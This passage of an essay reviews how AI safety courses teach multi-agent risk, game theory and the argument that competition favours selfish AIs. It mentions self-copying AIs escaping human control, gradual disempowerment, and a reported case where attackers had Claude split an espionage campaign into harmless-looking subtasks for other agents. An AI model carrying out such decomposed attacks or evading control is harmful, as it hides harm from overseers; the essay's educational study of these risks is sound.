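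The fourth unit also covers opponent shaping, in which an agent takes advantage of how its partner learns. For example, two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. If they go to the same one, the friend who prefers that composer gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the Stravinsky fan always chooses Stravinsky, a partner who learns by trial and error will get 0 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky, and so will learn to choose Stravinsky. The strategy Extort-2 exploits an adapting partner in a similar way.

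Opponent shaping could also teach other AIs to cooperate, even if they belong to someone else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's unit *7 Back-fire Risks* warns that skills such as making commitments and understanding other minds can make AIs more dangerous as well as more cooperative. The foundation also presents the textbook's collective action problem in a ten-minute exercise, asking students why, without outside pressure and agreements with one another, AI companies wouldn't train their agents to dislike unequal outcomes.

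The foundation has also run summer schools. Class Central's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* lists a 2023 lecture there by Vincent Conitzer, who leads a laboratory of the same name (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. FOCAL mentions a spring 2025 course on the subject that was somewhat broader than the lab's own research. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue in their paper *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that game theory needs new work because AI agents differ in some ways from the players it has traditionally studied.

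One difference is that an AI may face a copy of itself. In the textbook's prisoner's dilemma, if Alice thinks Bob will make the same choice as she does with probability *p*, she expects 8 − 7*p* years in jail if she stays silent and 3*p* years if she confesses. Silence looks better once *p* exceeds 80 percent, which is plausible if Alice and Bob are two copies of one program. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning. Others answer that her choice doesn't cause Bob's, so confessing still shortens her sentence whatever he does. The textbook's dominance argument assumes the second group is right.

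### Courses that give it less time

BlueDot Impact, which has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, gives the subject far less time in its main courses. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists the weekly topics of BlueDot's technical course in early 2023, and none was about multi-agent risk. The current version, *Technical AI Safety*, includes Hammond and colleagues' work as one of six core readings in its opening unit. *Unit 1* allows an hour and 50 minutes for all six, or about 18 minutes each if students divide the time equally. BlueDot presents the 30-hour course as preparation for fellowships such as ARENA, so a future researcher could start one after spending about 1 percent of the course on Hammond and colleagues' work.

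BlueDot Impact's other courses include more on racing. The newest outline of *AGI Strategy* begins with the race to build AI with general human abilities and includes a lesson called "Competition and coordination problems". An earlier version offered an optional path on gradual disempowerment, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* assigned a summary of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The newest outline has no lesson called "gradual disempowerment", though the readings may have moved elsewhere.

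Students in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course study racing between states. The fourth unit, *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, requires *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks co-wrote. The unit offers only the overview of Hammond and colleagues' classification, as optional reading.

The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, includes multi-agent risk in its basic classification, which divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks (Grey and Segerie, 2024, *Chapter 02*). Systemic risks arise when AI interacts with the incentives of politics, society and the economy, and no single person or company is liable for the result. Grey and Segerie mention evolution when they discuss AIs that copy themselves, which might "rapidly expand and evolve beyond human control". This concern is closer to the biologists' fear of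 feral AI than to Hendrycks's argument about companies that compete for customers.

Boaz Barak, who endorsed Hendrycks's textbook, taught a graduate course on AI safety, *CS 2881R*, at Harvard in autumn 2025. Its schedule has no session on multi-agent risk or natural selection. The closest sessions are one on economic impacts and one on military and surveillance uses, which covers strategic stability and the risk of escalation.

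| Course | Length | Main multi-agent content | Selection among AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Introduction to Cooperative AI** | 36–44 hours | The whole course | A reading on selection pressures and a game with evolving strategies |
| **BlueDot, technical** | 30 hours | One of six readings in the first unit | No lesson listed |
| **BlueDot, strategy** | 25 hours | A lesson on competition and coordination | No lesson listed |
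| **BlueDot, governance** | About 40 hours | Deterrence between states, in the fourth unit | No reading listed in that unit |
| **AI Safety Atlas, risks chapter** | About 2 hours | Systemic risks | A mention of self-copying AIs |
| **Harvard** | 13 lectures | Parts of two sessions | No session listed |

The last column describes what organizers published. If the evolutionary argument is missing there, the teacher didn't necessarily reject it. Someone teaching a course on current training methods might not have time for it, and students may raise it in discussion.

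Hendrycks's paper has reached at least one class outside AI safety. On 17 February 2026, Mahler Revsine presented its argument in a Johns Hopkins course on deep learning in genomics. People who work with genomes are well placed to ask how much AI variants differ, what they inherit and how to measure their fitness. The presentation shows interest in the paper, but not necessarily agreement with it.

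### What is worth teaching

The Center for AI Safety defends broad models by arguing that many of the textbook's frameworks apply across different scenarios. These frameworks also last longer than findings about particular AIs. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has not needed correction since 1950. In Affonso's experiments, however, cooperation almost disappeared between generations of OpenAI's small models, so a student who had memorized the earlier result would have been badly wrong about the next generation.

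A durable model can still be the wrong one for a given case. Students can solve both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt without learning which game governments are playing. To find out, they need evidence about what governments want and believe, which is usually assumed in game theory exercises.

Hammond and colleagues try to avoid this weakness by tying each risk, where they can, to a real event, an earlier study or a new experiment. Their examples, such as higher petrol prices and simulated traffic jams, are smaller in scale than the catastrophes some other writers describe. That makes their claims easier to check, but such examples can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

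*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an older blog post, argues that nobody had given a compelling explanation of why interactions among many aligned AIs might be catastrophic, though its writer still thought the ideas deserved more research. Kulveit and colleagues have since offered an explanation in their account of gradual disempowerment, which critics dispute. A course could present the question as open and assign readings from both sides.

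The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that some of the warnings have already come true. In one case disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave them to other Claude agents. The case is good evidence that a group of agents can do harm that is hard to see in any single step. It doesn't support the evolutionary argument, because people planned the attack and no AI had to outcompete another.

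The textbook presents the evolutionary argument alongside well-tested models, so students may mistake it for an established result. The argument is still worth teaching because it leads students to ask which traits competition rewards.

BlueDot Impact's governance course handles the contested proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* more carefully. In introducing the paper, BlueDot calls the proposal perhaps the most concrete attempt to work within a race, but warns that "red lines are unclear, observability is a nightmare", and that sabotage only delays progress. In the same unit, BlueDot applies an abstract essay about centralized and distributed agents to politics, and tells students that this interpretation is its own and not the essayist's. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise quotes a prediction that an economy of AI agents will emerge by accident, and asks students whether they agree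 and why.

A teacher could do the same with Hendrycks's argument by assigning it with Boudry and Friederich's reply and asking students what evidence would count against each premise. A company that withdrew a profitable but deceptive AI and kept its customers might be evidence against the premise that competition weakens human control. A trial in which people kept using the more honest of two AIs for months might be evidence against the premise that selection favours selfishness.

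The main obstacle to teaching multi-agent risk is time. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent risks are neglected partly because researchers haven't yet worked out how to make even a single AI safe, and a short course has good reason to begin with that problem. But a class needs only one session to play a repeated game with a current model, and Barak's course already had a group of students present an experiment at each lecture. If students ran the game once with options called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and once with neutral names, they could see how much the model responds to the payoffs and how much to the words.
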